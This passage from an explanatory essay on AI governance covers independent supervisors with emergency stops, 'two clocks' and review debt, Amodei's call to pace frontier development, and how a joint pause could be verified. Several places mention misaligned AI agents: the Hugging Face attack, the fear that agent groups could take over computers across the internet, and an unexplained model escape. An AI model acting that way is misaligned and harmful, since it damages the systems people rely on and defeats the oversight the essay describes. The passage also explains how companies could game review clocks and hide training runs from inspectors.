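Companies have reasons to hesitate to accept such a supervisor. A mistaken stop could waste an expensive training run, and the supervisor would still rely on company staff to explain what was happening. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore limit emergency stops to a short period unless the independent body extended them, and give companies a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, since supervisors may leave their strongest powers unused, as Credit Suisse's did.

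The arrangement could begin as a contract, without a new law. But a company facing a costly stop might withdraw or move its work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business, and they accept that binding unwilling companies will eventually require a law. Even then, a legal power to stop a system won't help if the system acts before anyone can respond.

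### Two clocks and review debt

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want to tie the pace of development to the pace of checking. Each company would publish two numbers for every new generation of its most advanced systems. The time to build runs from the start of training until the system is ready to release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review it defined in advance. The review would cover what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained.

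Both numbers are warning signs that checking may be falling behind, but neither measures safety. A thorough review could take longer than training without causing any problem, and a short one could be excellent. It matters more whether a company is building up *review debt*, meaning unresolved safety questions about one generation that it carries into the next.

The following figures are invented. Each new generation raises 30 safety questions, and the review team can resolve six a month, so a full review takes five months. Meanwhile, AI helps the company build each generation faster than the last:

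| Generation | Months until the next one is ready | Questions waiting | Questions resolved | Review debt carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 48 | 12 | 36 |

The team works at full speed throughout, but by the end the company has more unanswered questions than a new generation would raise.

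To prevent this, each company would publish a rule stating what it must finish before taking the next step. It might require the company to complete certain tests, review serious incidents, and resolve or explicitly accept each known uncertainty. In the example, a company that had to resolve all 30 questions before releasing the next generation would wait one month after the third generation, two after the fourth and three after the fifth. Building faster would no longer bring earlier releases unless the company also checked faster. If AI doubled the team's speed without making the reviews worse, the only wait would be half a month after the fifth generation. The rule would give companies a commercial reason to invest in checking.

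Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game both the clocks and the rule, "from the day they matter". A company could start the building clock late, define the review so narrowly that it leaves out the hardest questions, or declare a review complete before the team understands the system. They propose that the supervisor keep the clocks, retain the original logs, check a sample of decisions and publish any change to the counting method. Until there is a supervisor, the company would keep its own clocks and say so.

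Letting companies explicitly accept uncertainties may be the easiest part of the method to abuse, because a company in a hurry could accept all of them. Naming the person who accepted each one would discourage this but not prevent it. Counting questions can also mislead, since one unexplained escape may matter more than 30 minor oddities. The method also assumes separate generations of models, so a company that updated its models continuously would have to decide where one generation ended and the next began.

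One company could publish the clocks on its own, because doing so wouldn't slow it down or reveal how its models work. But a company that followed a strict completion rule on its own could fall behind rivals that didn't.

### The campaign to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan.

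In his September essay, Amodei went further and argued that companies should slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

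- companies admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress
- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones

Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. How much companies would have to slow down depends on when they start. If those levels are a year away at the current speed, gaining a year means halving the speed. If they are three years away, it means cutting the speed by a quarter.

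Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Carlsmith also sees an advantage in waiting for a "sweet spot", when AI systems can help a great deal with safety but can't yet take over. But he acknowledges that earlier restraint might have given people useful practice, and he thinks it is reasonable to doubt people who race toward danger while promising to slow down at the last moment.

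Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said people still had to work out the details. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Companies could still use the withheld models internally to build newer ones.

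Others disagreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for AI, among those who would rather improve engineering inside the companies than slow down. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

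By December, the first step had advanced furthest. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, that the White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry, and that the US government had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures help people observe and report problems but don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

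Amodei also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, pace development at the frontier, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. In his 2 December commentary, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate" and that the company draws others into a race by taking part in it. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks a leading company can also pull its rivals toward safer practices.

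One example of voluntary pacing so far is Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help develop its successor. If each model generation takes four months, this wait lengthens the cycle by about 12 per cent. The wait would have to last four months to double the time available for corrections.

### Why one company's pause isn't enough

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its closest rival and pauses for six months. The rival catches up after three months and keeps going. The pause therefore delays the most advanced AI by only three months, and a less careful company may now be in front. If the second company pauses instead, the most advanced AI isn't delayed at all.

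A pause might do somewhat more than this, because rivals would have less to copy and might feel less pressure to hurry. But they could also hire the paused company's staff and win its customers. Investors add to the pressure not to pause, and a company that has committed to buying large amounts of computing power can't easily give up income. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026, many of them lasting years.

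Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest an agreement whose binding stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, as treaties often do, so that no company has to go first. But the signatories could still delay the most advanced AI only by as long as their lead over the best company outside the agreement. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

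The same reasoning applies to countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would lengthen the American lead and give democratic countries more time to slow down. But the restrictions also give China a reason to distrust the proposal and build its own chips faster, which would make the third step, a global agreement, harder to reach.

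### How could anyone verify a joint pause?

Each participant in a joint pause would need evidence that the others were keeping to it. Large training runs are the easiest activity to check, because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could compare a company's declared work with its computing records, and embedded evaluators could see how staff used the machines. Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at their missile sites.

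Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres, as nuclear inspectors learned to look for undeclared sites in Iraq. They would need to find a secret run before it gave the cheating side a decisive lead. If a run takes four months and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each month, they have a 59 per cent chance of finding it in time. To have a 95 per cent chance, they would need a monthly chance of about 53 per cent. Carlsmith hopes that AI could help develop better monitoring, such as chips that report how people use them and inspections that protect trade secrets. Both sides would first have to trust these tools.

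Better algorithms are harder to detect than large training runs. A small team could make a discovery during a pause and use it as soon as the pause ended, so the pause might only postpone some of the progress. Inspectors could restrict experiments that need a lot of computing power, but researchers could still work out new ideas without running them.

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require inspectors to measure how much AI contributes to research, and that contribution leaves fewer physical traces than a training run. Inspectors would have to distinguish an agent that corrects a programmer's code from one that chooses the experiment, and companies could describe the same work either way. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent depends on judgements of this kind, made by its own models. Before rivals could enforce a limit on one another, they would need a definition of AI's contribution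 that outside inspectors could apply to all of them.
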